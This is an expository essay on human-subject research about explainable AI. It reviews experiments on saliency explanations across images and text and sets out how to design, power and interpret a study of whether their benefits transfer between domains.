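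The rate has more than doubled although people agree with the model on only ten more reviews in a hundred, so Schmidt and Biessmann's headline result, that explanations more than doubled productivity, is less dramatic than it sounds. People also score higher on this measure when they copy the model's mistakes. Schmidt and Biessmann therefore proposed dividing the rate by the same rate calculated with the true labels. A ratio above 1 means that people's answers match the model's more closely than they match the true labels.

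Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, showed 62 crowd workers photographs of happy and angry faces with only the pixels that had the highest saliency scores visible. The visible share grew in ten steps from 5% to 60%. People recognised the expression most accurately with pixels chosen by Guided Backpropagation, followed by LRP and then plain gradients. The gap was widest when about 15% of the picture was visible. The methods did not rank clearly by the network's own accuracy on the same masked pictures. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) is a shorter account of the same experiment, not a replication.

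The ranking may have little to do with explaining the network. On the full set of 114 faces, the network was right about 59% of the time, and always answering "happy" would have been right about 61% of the time, so there was probably not much for an explanation to reveal. But Guided Backpropagation tends to pick out edges even when a network's weights are random, and a face reduced to its edges is still easy to read. In Kares and colleagues' experiment, where people had to judge the classifier rather than the picture, Guided Backpropagation did worse than Grad-CAM.

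Biessmann and Refiano also found that people chose the same wrong answer as the network somewhat more often with Guided Backpropagation, and interpreted this as excessive trust. However, the screen showed only the masked face and the answer buttons, not the network's answer. People who made the same mistake as the network may have seen pixels that made an angry face look happy.

The two experiments use the same measure of quality and the same source of participants, but they have no attribution method in common, so they can't show whether a ranking of methods carries over. The display also differed. The researchers note that people take in pictures much faster than text, and they thought this called for a different design.

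A later image experiment from the group, Chiaburu, Hausser and Biessmann's *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), had the baseline that the first two lacked. In it, 1,200 people were asked to identify biological species in images. AI assistance made people more accurate, but adding an explanation to the model's prediction did not significantly improve their accuracy further. People shown explanations also copied more of the model's predictions, including wrong ones, and were not significantly better at the task afterwards.

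The species experiment and Schmidt and Biessmann's text experiment used different comparison groups. Schmidt and Biessmann's group saw neither the explanation nor the model's answer, so their explanations could have helped by hinting at the answer. The comparison group in the species experiment already had the model's answer. Together, the two results therefore don't establish that explanations double productivity on text and add nothing on images.

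### What the pooled reviews contain

A review with enough studies of each domain can compare domains even if no single experiment covers more than one. Müller describes two earlier reviews of whether explanations improve people's performance across many types of data. Schemmer and colleagues (2022) found that people given explanations performed better than people working without AI, but found no benefit over seeing the AI's output alone. Fok and Weld (2023) found no general improvement, and argued that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer.

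According to Müller, each review included only two or three studies of image classification. With so few, one unusual experiment could reverse the average, so neither review is strong evidence about whether images differ from text. Other reviews have similar gaps. For example, Kandul and colleagues reviewed 11 publications on image classification and concluded that explanations rarely improve performance, but many of those publications tested something other than saliency maps or measured something other than performance. Müller solved the problem for images by reviewing only image studies, 68 in total, but these can't be compared with text studies until someone collects those by the same rules.

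Schemmer and colleagues' review reportedly found larger benefits for text than for tabular data, the reverse of what Hase and Bansal found with LIME. The choice of comparison group may again explain part of this discrepancy. If the review compared assisted people with people who had no AI, the difference between text and tables reflects the benefit of the AI's answers as well as that of the explanations. An AI that outperformed people by more on the text tasks would then produce the same pattern even if the explanations had no effect.

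Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) grouped experiments by task in a meta-analysis of people working with AI. People and AI together did better at creating content than at making decisions, relative to whichever of the two did better alone. The meta-analysis covered collaboration in general, so it doesn't show what saliency explanations contribute, but it is a reason to expect that a pooled average will depend on which tasks the studies used.

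### How different tasks can look like different data

Suppose that explanations raise people's accuracy by 10 points when they judge a model and by 2 points when they decide about a case, and that these gains are the same for images and text. Suppose also that researchers who study images mostly ask people to judge the model, while researchers who study text mostly ask for decisions. A reviewer who collects ten studies of each would find this (the numbers are invented):

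| Type of data | Studies of judging the model | Studies of deciding about the case | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 8, with a gain of 10 points each | 2, with a gain of 2 points each | 8.4 points |
| Text | 2, with a gain of 10 points each | 8, with a gain of 2 points each | 3.6 points |

Explanations seem more than twice as useful for images, even though the type of data makes no difference to anyone in the table. Adding more studies in the same proportions would make the estimate of this false difference more precise and more statistically significant.

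The mix of tasks can even reverse a real difference. If explanations helped by two points more on text than on images in both tasks, the text gains would be 12 and 4 points and their average would be 5.6, well below the 8.4 for images. A reviewer who reported only the averages would recommend explanations for images, even though they help more on text.

The same arithmetic applies to anything that changes the size of the effect and is unevenly spread between domains, such as the share of wrong answers or the number of experts. Using the same experimental set-up in every domain doesn't remove the problem if several features change together. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested written warnings about where an AI tends to fail. It used the same core set-up for three classification tasks, which deliberately differed in data type, people's accuracy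 and the AI's accuracy to make it less likely that a result depended on one domain. A benefit in all three tasks would be good evidence of generality, but if the warnings had helped in only one, the design could not have shown that data type was the reason.

### Changing the task while the data stay the same

If tasks explain much of the difference between domains, changing the task within one domain should also change the results. Buçinca and colleagues (2020) tested this by comparing two kinds of explanation in two tasks. The explanation that did better when people predicted the AI's answers did not do better when they made the decisions themselves. Müller cites the same work for the related finding that which explanation does better can depend on whether researchers ask for people's opinions or measure their performance.

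Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's experiments on text suggest the same thing. LIME did well when people guessed a network's answer from a few words. But when people chose between a good and a bad network for classifying scientific abstracts, LRP and DeepLIFT, another attribution method, did best, at least when both networks were right.

Hase and Bansal ran both of their tests on text and tables for all five kinds of explanation, so their figures allow a direct but crude comparison between the effect of the task and the effect of the data. The prototype method lowered accuracy by 2.6 points when people predicted answers to new cases and raised it by 9.5 points when they predicted answers to altered ones. Across the five kinds of explanation, the gain differed by an average of 6.1 points between the two tests and 5.2 points between text and tables, regardless of direction. Given the margins of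 error, chance alone would produce differences of about this size, so the experiment doesn't show that the task matters more than the data, or that either matters.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that Limpijankit and colleagues (2025) extended the version of the prediction test with altered inputs to text generation, and found that explanations helped more on tasks that depend on skill than on tasks that depend on knowledge. Both kinds of task involve generated text, so the data type can't explain this difference either.

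Fok and Weld's idea about verification suggests why the task should matter. Showing someone the features behind an answer helps them catch a mistake only if they can tell that those features don't support the answer. *You can only verify when you know the answer* tested this with 200 people and decisions that varied in difficulty. Explanations reduced overreliance when decisions were easy. The benefit disappeared as decisions became harder, and explanations may have increased overreliance when decisions were hardest.

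However, a task can be difficult because the answer is hard to find or because it is hard to confirm. A missing component on a circuit board is hard to find but easy to confirm once a heatmap marks it, whereas a fake hotel review is hard to confirm even when every suspicious word is highlighted. Highlights still raised accuracy on the hotel reviews, mostly because they led people to follow an AI that was more accurate than they were, so the gain would last only as long as the AI stayed more accurate.

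Differences in task, as researchers currently describe them, don't explain all the contradictory findings. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* attributes many contradictions to vague task descriptions, but it also cites studies that disagreed about whether experts trust the AI too much, even though the AI played the same role in each, suggesting one option for a person to accept or reject. Either the tasks differed in ways that this description misses, or something other than the task caused the disagreement.

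### Whether users carry their understanding with them

*Transferable XAI* addresses whether a person who has learned how one AI system works can apply that knowledge to another. This question is separate from whether a finding holds in two domains, which can be true even if no user moves between them. The paper uses explanations that give each attribute a weight. It defines "domain" more broadly than most papers do, as a subset of cases, a prediction task or a set of attributes.

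In one of its examples, an extra thousand square feet adds $63,000 to the price of a small house and $240,000 to that of a large one. Someone who applies the first figure to large houses will be wrong by $177,000 for every thousand square feet. The proposed remedy is to teach the relationship between the two explanations. In general form, it is

new weights = A × old weights + b

For the houses, the user adds b, a difference of $177,000, to the old weight. For heart disease and diabetes, A rescales each weight. Body mass index affects the risk of both diseases at the same rate, so its weight doesn't change, while chest pain counts for less in diabetes. If the second system uses different attributes, such as height and weight instead of body mass index, A converts one set into the other. The method keeps the number of changes small so that people can remember them.

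The researchers tested this on two pairs of predictions: heart disease and diabetes, and fine and coarse air pollution. People understood the second system best when they were given linked explanations, rather than an explanation of only one system or separate explanations of both. They recalled the factors better and made decisions that matched the system's more closely, although the linked explanations took more mental effort.

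Both pairs consist of closely related predictions from numerical attributes, so the experiments don't show whether learning to read saliency maps on photographs helps people read highlighted text, or whether habits from one would mislead them on the other. Such habits could also affect comparisons between domains. Ten of Hase and Bansal's participants took a second test with a different dataset and a different kind of explanation, and what they learned from the first may have influenced their results on the second.

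## What a cross-domain study would have to show

No experiment described so far gave people the same kind of saliency explanation for photographs and for text, then measured how much it improved their performance on each. Jeyakumar and colleagues asked only about preferences, and Hase and Bansal didn't use images.

Suppose researchers want to know whether heatmaps, which help people inspect circuit boards, also help them check text. Some participants check photographs of circuit boards for defects, with a faultless board for comparison, as in Senoner and colleagues' experiment. Others check rental agreements for altered clauses, with the standard agreement for comparison. In both tasks, a classifier labels the item "faulty" or "fine", and the participant makes the final decision.

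### Stating the claim

Researchers first have to decide whether they are testing the transfer of direction, size, ranking or mechanism. To test size, they need a margin, such as gains within three percentage points of each other. To test ranking, they need at least two attribution methods that run on both classifiers, such as LIME and occlusion. To test a mechanism, they have to predict which cases the explanations will help with.

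Researchers should publish this choice before collecting data. Otherwise they could report a gain of eight points on boards and three on agreements as either a success or a failure.

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim observe in *External Validity* that writing on generalisation consists mostly of "threats", or explanations of what may go wrong, and rarely states the assumptions under which a result would carry over. They think researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because listing threats looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism. For example, a paper on saliency maps names a threat when it warns that its results may not apply to text. An assumption that other researchers could test would be that the gain depends only on whether people can check the highlighted spot.

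### Crossing displays with domains

The researchers randomly assign each participant to one of two domains and one of three displays, which makes six groups. All six see the classifier's answer and its confidence. In each domain, one group sees nothing else, one also sees a saliency explanation, and one also sees a placebo explanation. Without random assignment to a domain, the people checking agreements might be more careful readers than the people in the other domain. Experts can't be randomly assigned to a domain, because their expertise is specific to one, such as radiology or law.

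Participants should see only one display, to avoid the practice effects that were possible in Hase and Bansal's experiment.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Correct decisions | Circuit boards | Rental agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's answer only | 72% | 73% |
| Answer and placebo explanation | 73% | 77% |
| Answer and saliency explanation | 80% | 78% |
| Classifier alone | 80% | 80% |

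The explanations add eight points on boards and five on agreements compared with the no-explanation baseline. They add seven points on boards and one on agreements compared with the placebo. Most of the gain on agreements came from having any highlights at all, perhaps because highlights made people follow a classifier that was better than they were. Without the placebo groups, the researchers would have concluded that the benefit carried over fairly well.

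The last row needs no participants because the researchers can score the classifier's own answers on the same cases. It shows that people with heatmaps did no better than the classifier alone.

Placebos should be equally believable in every domain, because a less believable placebo is a weaker test. Random patches on a circuit board may look plausible, but random highlights in an agreement will often land on "the" and "of", and participants may see that they are meaningless. The researchers could instead take each placebo from another item in the same domain, keep the amount of colour the same, and ask a separate group how believable it looks.

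### Matching the tasks

Participants already make the same decision in both tasks. The researchers also need to match how often the classifier is wrong, what kinds of mistakes it makes and how well people do unaided. For example, they might choose items so that the classifier is right on 80% in each domain and its errors are split evenly between missed faults and false alarms. They would then run a pilot study to find items on which people score about 70% unaided.

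Matching has its own risks. Some items will have seemed hard in the pilot only because a few participants were unlucky, and will look easier in the main experiment, so the researchers should confirm the match with new participants. *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets*, which concerns experiments on spoken words, includes the choice of test items among researchers' many decisions and warns that opportunistic use of such flexibility can make even impossible results statistically significant. Someone who picks the agreements by hand may unintentionally pick those with the most helpful highlights. It is safer to write down the rule for which items qualify and have a computer draw from them at random.

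Matched items are also unrepresentative. If the classifier is normally right on 97% of agreements but on only 80% of those in the experiment, the experiment tests whether text and images differ when the other features are equal. Estimating how much highlights would help in a letting agency takes a further calculation, described below.

### Checking faithfulness in each domain

If the text highlights don't reflect what the classifier computed, a null result on agreements could be due to a faulty explanation. The researchers therefore have to check faithfulness before recruiting anyone, using the classifiers and items from the experiment. They could run the randomisation check and a deletion test that compares removing the highlighted parts with removing randomly chosen ones, using the same kinds of scores and similarity measures in both domains.

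Researchers might also plant a feature that the classifier must depend on and check whether the display marks it. Chaszczewicz cautions that results from data with a known correct explanation don't necessarily hold for real data, so this test can only supplement the deletion test. She also cites work arguing against judging one attribution method by its agreement with another, because this assumes that one of them is nearly ideal.

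The researchers should also record how often the map marks the real fault, since this may help participants even if the map describes the classifier poorly.

### Sampling tasks and cases

Even a perfectly run version of this experiment has only one task in each domain. If g is the gain from explanations, then

g(boards) − g(agreements) = [average g for images − average g for text] + [peculiarity of boards − peculiarity of agreements]

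where a peculiarity is how far one task departs from the average for its domain. The experiment measures only the left-hand side. No number of participants can separate the two brackets on the right, and matching removes only the peculiarities that the researchers have thought of. The invented review in which explanations seemed twice as useful for images had the same problem, spread over twenty studies.

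The effect of explanations may vary widely between tasks within one domain. In the last test in Colin and colleagues' experiments, Grad-CAM raised accuracy by 21.2 percentage points on huskies and wolves and by 3.8 points on leaves, and lowered it by 4.7 points on foxes. Researchers who found a five-point gain on text could have concluded that explanations help much more on images, about equally on both, or only on text, depending on which of these image tasks they used for comparison.

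A cross-domain study would need several tasks per domain. Müller found that features of the explanations, such as the attribution method, had surprisingly little influence on the results of image studies. If that is right, researchers would learn more by adding tasks than by adding methods, unless their claim is about how the methods rank.

The items within a task raise the same issue. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* illustrates it with two possible titles for a brain-imaging paper. The first reports a stronger response to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", and the second reports a stronger response to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would prefer the second, but with so few words, the difference could easily come from "chair" alone.

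A statistical model can account for this by treating the items as a random effect, meaning as a sample from a larger population, so that variation among them counts as a source of uncertainty. Judd, Westfall and Kenny, in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), recommend models with random effects for both participants and stimuli and show that leaving out either can substantially bias the results. Tal Yarkoni extends the argument in *The generalizability crisis* (2020), pointing out that psychologists routinely treat participants as random effects but seldom do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, even when they clearly want to generalise over them. He argues that this can greatly increase the rate of false positives.

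### Comparing trust between domains

If the researchers also measure trust, they have to show that the questionnaire works the same way in both domains. This property is called measurement invariance. In a simple model, a person's answer to a question is

answer = a + b × trust + error

Here b is how strongly the answer depends on trust, and a is the answer when trust is zero. People may hesitate to agree with the statement "I would rely on this system for an important decision" when the system classifies rental agreements, however much they trust it, because they consider a rental agreement more important than a circuit board. If a were 1.0 for circuit boards and 0.2 for rental agreements, and b were 1 for both, participants whose trust is 4 in both domains would answer 5.0 and 4.2. The classifier for rental agreements would then seem less trustworthy, although participants trust both classifiers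 equally.

If b is the same in both domains but a differs, researchers can still compare how much explanations raise trust in each, because a disappears when they subtract the baseline group's average. They can't if b also differs, because the same rise in trust then changes the two averages by different amounts. If b is 1 for boards and 0.5 for agreements, for example, a one-point rise in trust adds one point to the average for boards and half a point to the average for agreements.

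The questionnaire must also measure trust the same way with and without explanations. Answers to "I can see why the system gave this answer" may reflect trust in the baseline group but only the presence of highlights on the screen in the other groups. To test invariance, researchers ask several questions about trust and compare a model in which a and b are equal across groups with one in which they can vary. If the second model fits clearly better, they should drop the questions that cause the difference or stop comparing the groups' averages.

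### How many people it takes

The 5.6-point gain that Alqaraawi and colleagues found is a reasonable size to plan for. Suppose that participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 points, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the effect with a two-sided test at the 5% level. In one domain they need

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 5.6² ≈ 113

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Two groups make 226 people.

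Detecting a 5.6-point difference between the gains in two domains takes more. The researchers now subtract one gain from another, and each gain has its own error, so the variance doubles:

n per cell = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 5.6² = 225

The study also needs four groups instead of two, which brings the total to 900 people, not counting any placebo groups. Detecting a difference of 2.8 points, such as a gain of 5.6 points in one domain and half that in the other, would take 3,600. Colin and colleagues had 30 people per condition. With the same standard deviation, that is enough to detect gains of about 11 points within one set of pictures, but not to compare modest gains between sets.

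Part of the 15 points is luck. If someone guesses every answer, the standard deviation of their score is 13 points on 14 two-choice questions and 8 points on 40. Asking each person more questions is often cheaper than recruiting more people, at least until the participants get tired.

These calculations ignore variation among items. Suppose everyone in a domain sees the same 20 items, the gain from explanations varies among items with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the true average gain is the same for images and text. An analysis that treats only the 900 participants as a sample would report a significant difference between the domains about 45% of the time, instead of 5%. To detect a real 5.6-point difference, researchers would need at least 113 items per domain even with unlimited participants. With about 225 items per domain, they would need roughly 450 people per cell, or 1,800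 in all. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) covers statistical power in such designs.

The number of tasks needed is a bigger obstacle. The three Grad-CAM results above have a standard deviation of about 13 points. If tasks vary that much within each domain, a study would need around 85 tasks per domain to detect a 5.6-point difference between images and text. This estimate is very rough because it rests on three tasks that Colin and colleagues chose to represent different uses of explanations. Pairing each image task with a similar text task would reduce the number needed. If the gains on paired tasks had a correlation of 0.8, about 17 pairs would be enough.

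### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

Suppose the researchers recruit 60 people per cell and find a gain of seven points on boards and three on agreements. The first gain is statistically significant and the second isn't, but the difference between them is four points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 12, so it isn't significant. The researchers therefore can't conclude that explanations help with images but not with text. They also can't conclude that the gains are equal, because the gain on boards could easily be 10 points larger than the gain on agreements.

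An equivalence test can support a claim that the gains are close. The researchers decide beforehand on the largest difference they consider unimportant, then test whether the true difference lies within that margin. In the usual version, the gains count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference falls entirely inside the margin. The interval here runs from about −2 to 10 points, so the test does not show equivalence for a margin of 5.6 points.

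If the gains are truly identical, a study needs about 980 people to have an 80% chance of showing that they differ by less than 5.6 points. With a three-point margin, it needs about 3,400. The margin should depend on what people will do with the result. A 5.6-point margin is useless to a company that would buy the highlighting software for any gain above two points, because a five-point gain on images could count as equivalent to no gain on text.

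Two gains can be both significantly different and equivalent. With 900 people per cell, a difference of 2.5 points would have a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 4.5, so the gains would almost certainly differ, but by less than 5.6 points.

### Predicting the effect in a new domain

Explanations could work in exactly the same way in two domains and still produce different average gains, because the cases differ. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim give a method for deciding when researchers can calculate an effect in a new population from an experiment in another. In its simplest form, the transport formula is

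P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over all values of z

Here y is the outcome, such as a correct decision, and z is the type of case. do(x) means that the researchers set the display to x instead of letting people choose it. P is a probability in the domain where they ran the experiment, and P\* is a probability in the new one. The formula weights the old experiment's results for each type of case by how common that type is in the new domain. The predicted gain is the formula's result with the explanation minus its result without it.

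For example, call a case location-specific if people can check the classifier's answer by looking at one spot. A missing component is location-specific, and so is an altered deposit in a rental agreement. Two clauses that are harmless separately but contradict each other are not. Suppose an experiment on boards finds that explanations add 10 points on location-specific cases and cost 2 points on others (the numbers are invented):

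| Location-specific cases | Calculation | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 | 5.2 points |
| 20% | 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 | 0.4 points |

If 60% of the boards and 20% of the agreements are location-specific, the average gain nearly vanishes on text, even though explanations work the same way in both cases. The formula predicts that highlights will do harm when the location-specific share is below about 17%. Researchers can use the same calculation to apply results from an artificially matched set of items to the mixture that a letting agency actually sees.

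The formula depends on strong assumptions. Among cases of the same type, it assumes that no other difference between the domains changes the results. That would be false if, say, highlights made people skip the rest of an agreement but not the rest of a photograph. The original experiment must also include every type of case found in the new domain, the explanation must not affect which type a case belongs to, and the displays and outcomes must be comparable. Pearl and Bareinboim express such assumptions in selection diagrams, causal graphs that mark where two populations may differ. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) addresses the more general problem of whether an effect can be transported at all.

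Errors in the first experiment also carry over into the prediction. If the true effect of explanations on the other cases were a gain of one point instead of a loss of two, the predicted gain on agreements would be 2.8 points.

Pearl and Bareinboim developed the method for populations in which experiments are impossible. Researchers studying saliency explanations can usually run the second experiment, so the formula is more useful to them as a test of its assumptions. If it predicts a gain of 0.4 points and they measure a gain of six points in the experiment on agreements, with an interval from three to nine, at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

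### Many small experiments

*Beyond playing 20 questions with nature* (Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) argues that behavioural researchers should stop designing experiments one at a time. Separate experiments differ in so many undocumented ways that nobody can work out why their results disagree, and a meta-analysis can't recover information the original researchers never recorded. The paper proposes listing every feature that might matter, treating each possible experiment as a point in the space those features define, and running many small experiments sampled from that space. A statistical model then predicts the results of experiments nobody has run, and the researchers check some of those predictions.

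For saliency explanations, the features might be the data type, whether people judge the model or the case, the AI's accuracy, whether its errors are easy to confirm, how hard the task is for unaided people, the length or size of the input, the number of colours, and whether the AI's confidence is visible. With two settings for each of these eight features, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible experiments, and running them all with 20 people each would take 5,120 people. Each experiment would be tiny, but half would use images and half text, with the other seven features balanced. If we count only the variation among people, that is enough to detect a difference of less than 2.5 points between the average gains on images and text. Müller's published table, which describes her 68 studies on 70 variables, would be a good source of further features. However, each added feature with two settings doubles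 the number of experiments, so twenty features would give more than a million.

Almaatouq and colleagues give the example of a claim that cues people can't consciously see affect how they trade speed for accuracy. Baribault and colleagues (2018) randomly varied 16 features of the original experiment, including the colour of the cue, across nearly 5,000 small experiments. The cues affected behaviour only in the experiments where people could see them. A single replication with different colours might also have failed to find the effect, but it wouldn't have shown whether the colours were the reason.

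Almaatouq and colleagues estimate that exploring about 100 points with separate papers costs tens of millions of dollars, nearly all of it in salaries, while one large experiment covering the same points would cost about $2 million. Their rough estimate assumes that a single team could plan work that would otherwise have taken decades of trial and error. They seem right that salaries would be most of the cost if the participants were crowd workers. Colin and colleagues paid $1.40 per participant, so 5,120 people would cost about $7,200, which is less than the salary of the person analysing the data, though radiologists would cost far more.

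A large number of experiments doesn't guarantee a broad sample. If all 128 text experiments use hotel reviews, the study still has only one set of texts, and the gain might differ for contracts. The researchers would also need to vary the datasets and classifiers, and building those takes more work than recruiting crowd workers. The researchers may also leave out a feature that matters. Almaatouq and colleagues accept this but note that researchers can detect a missing feature when experiments that look identical in the design space produce different results.

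### Testing only where the explanation will be used

A letting agency might reasonably object that it doesn't care about circuit boards. It could test whether highlights help 226 of its own customers check its agreements, without having to match anything or defend any assumption about transfer. Chaszczewicz's conclusion that no attribution method is dependable across all tasks supports this approach. Almaatouq and colleagues agree that if nothing about the rest of a design space can be inferred from results in one part, applied researchers can still test the exact point that interests them.

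The objection is right for a decision about one product, because a local test answers the agency's question more directly than any cross-domain study could. But the answer applies only to the classifier, customers and agreements in the test. When the agency replaces its classifier, it has to repeat the test or assume that the result carries over to the new one, which is also a claim of transfer. A company with four products would need about 900 people to test them separately, as many as the two-domain comparison, and would still not know what to expect from a fifth. No single local test can support a general guideline or a paper's claim that "saliency explanations improve human decisions."

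### Results that would refute transfer

A claim of transfer is only worth testing if some result could count against it. For boards and agreements, these results would:

| Claim | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Explanations help in both domains | A clear gain on boards, with either a clear loss on agreements or a gain shown to be equivalent to zero |
| The gains are about the same size | A confidence interval for the difference that lies entirely outside the agreed margin |
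| The same attribution method is best | LIME clearly beats occlusion on boards, and occlusion clearly beats LIME on agreements |
| Explanations help by showing people where to check | A placebo that works as well as the real explanation, or gains no larger on location-specific cases than on others |

The ranking of methods is the hardest claim to refute, because methods often differ by very little. Detecting a two-point difference between two methods takes about 880 people per group, or some 3,500 for two methods in two domains. Most disagreements between published rankings come from experiments far too small to detect such a difference.

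With one task per domain, even a clear result in the table would refute transfer only between those two tasks. Refuting a claim about images and text in general would require the same pattern across a sample of tasks from each domain. To extend the study to recommendation, the researchers would also have to measure effectiveness instead of correct decisions.

If the highlights fail the faithfulness check on agreements, the experiment can't test any of the claims in the table, because participants would see highlights that don't explain the classifier. The failure would still refute a different claim, that the attribution method is as faithful on text as on images.
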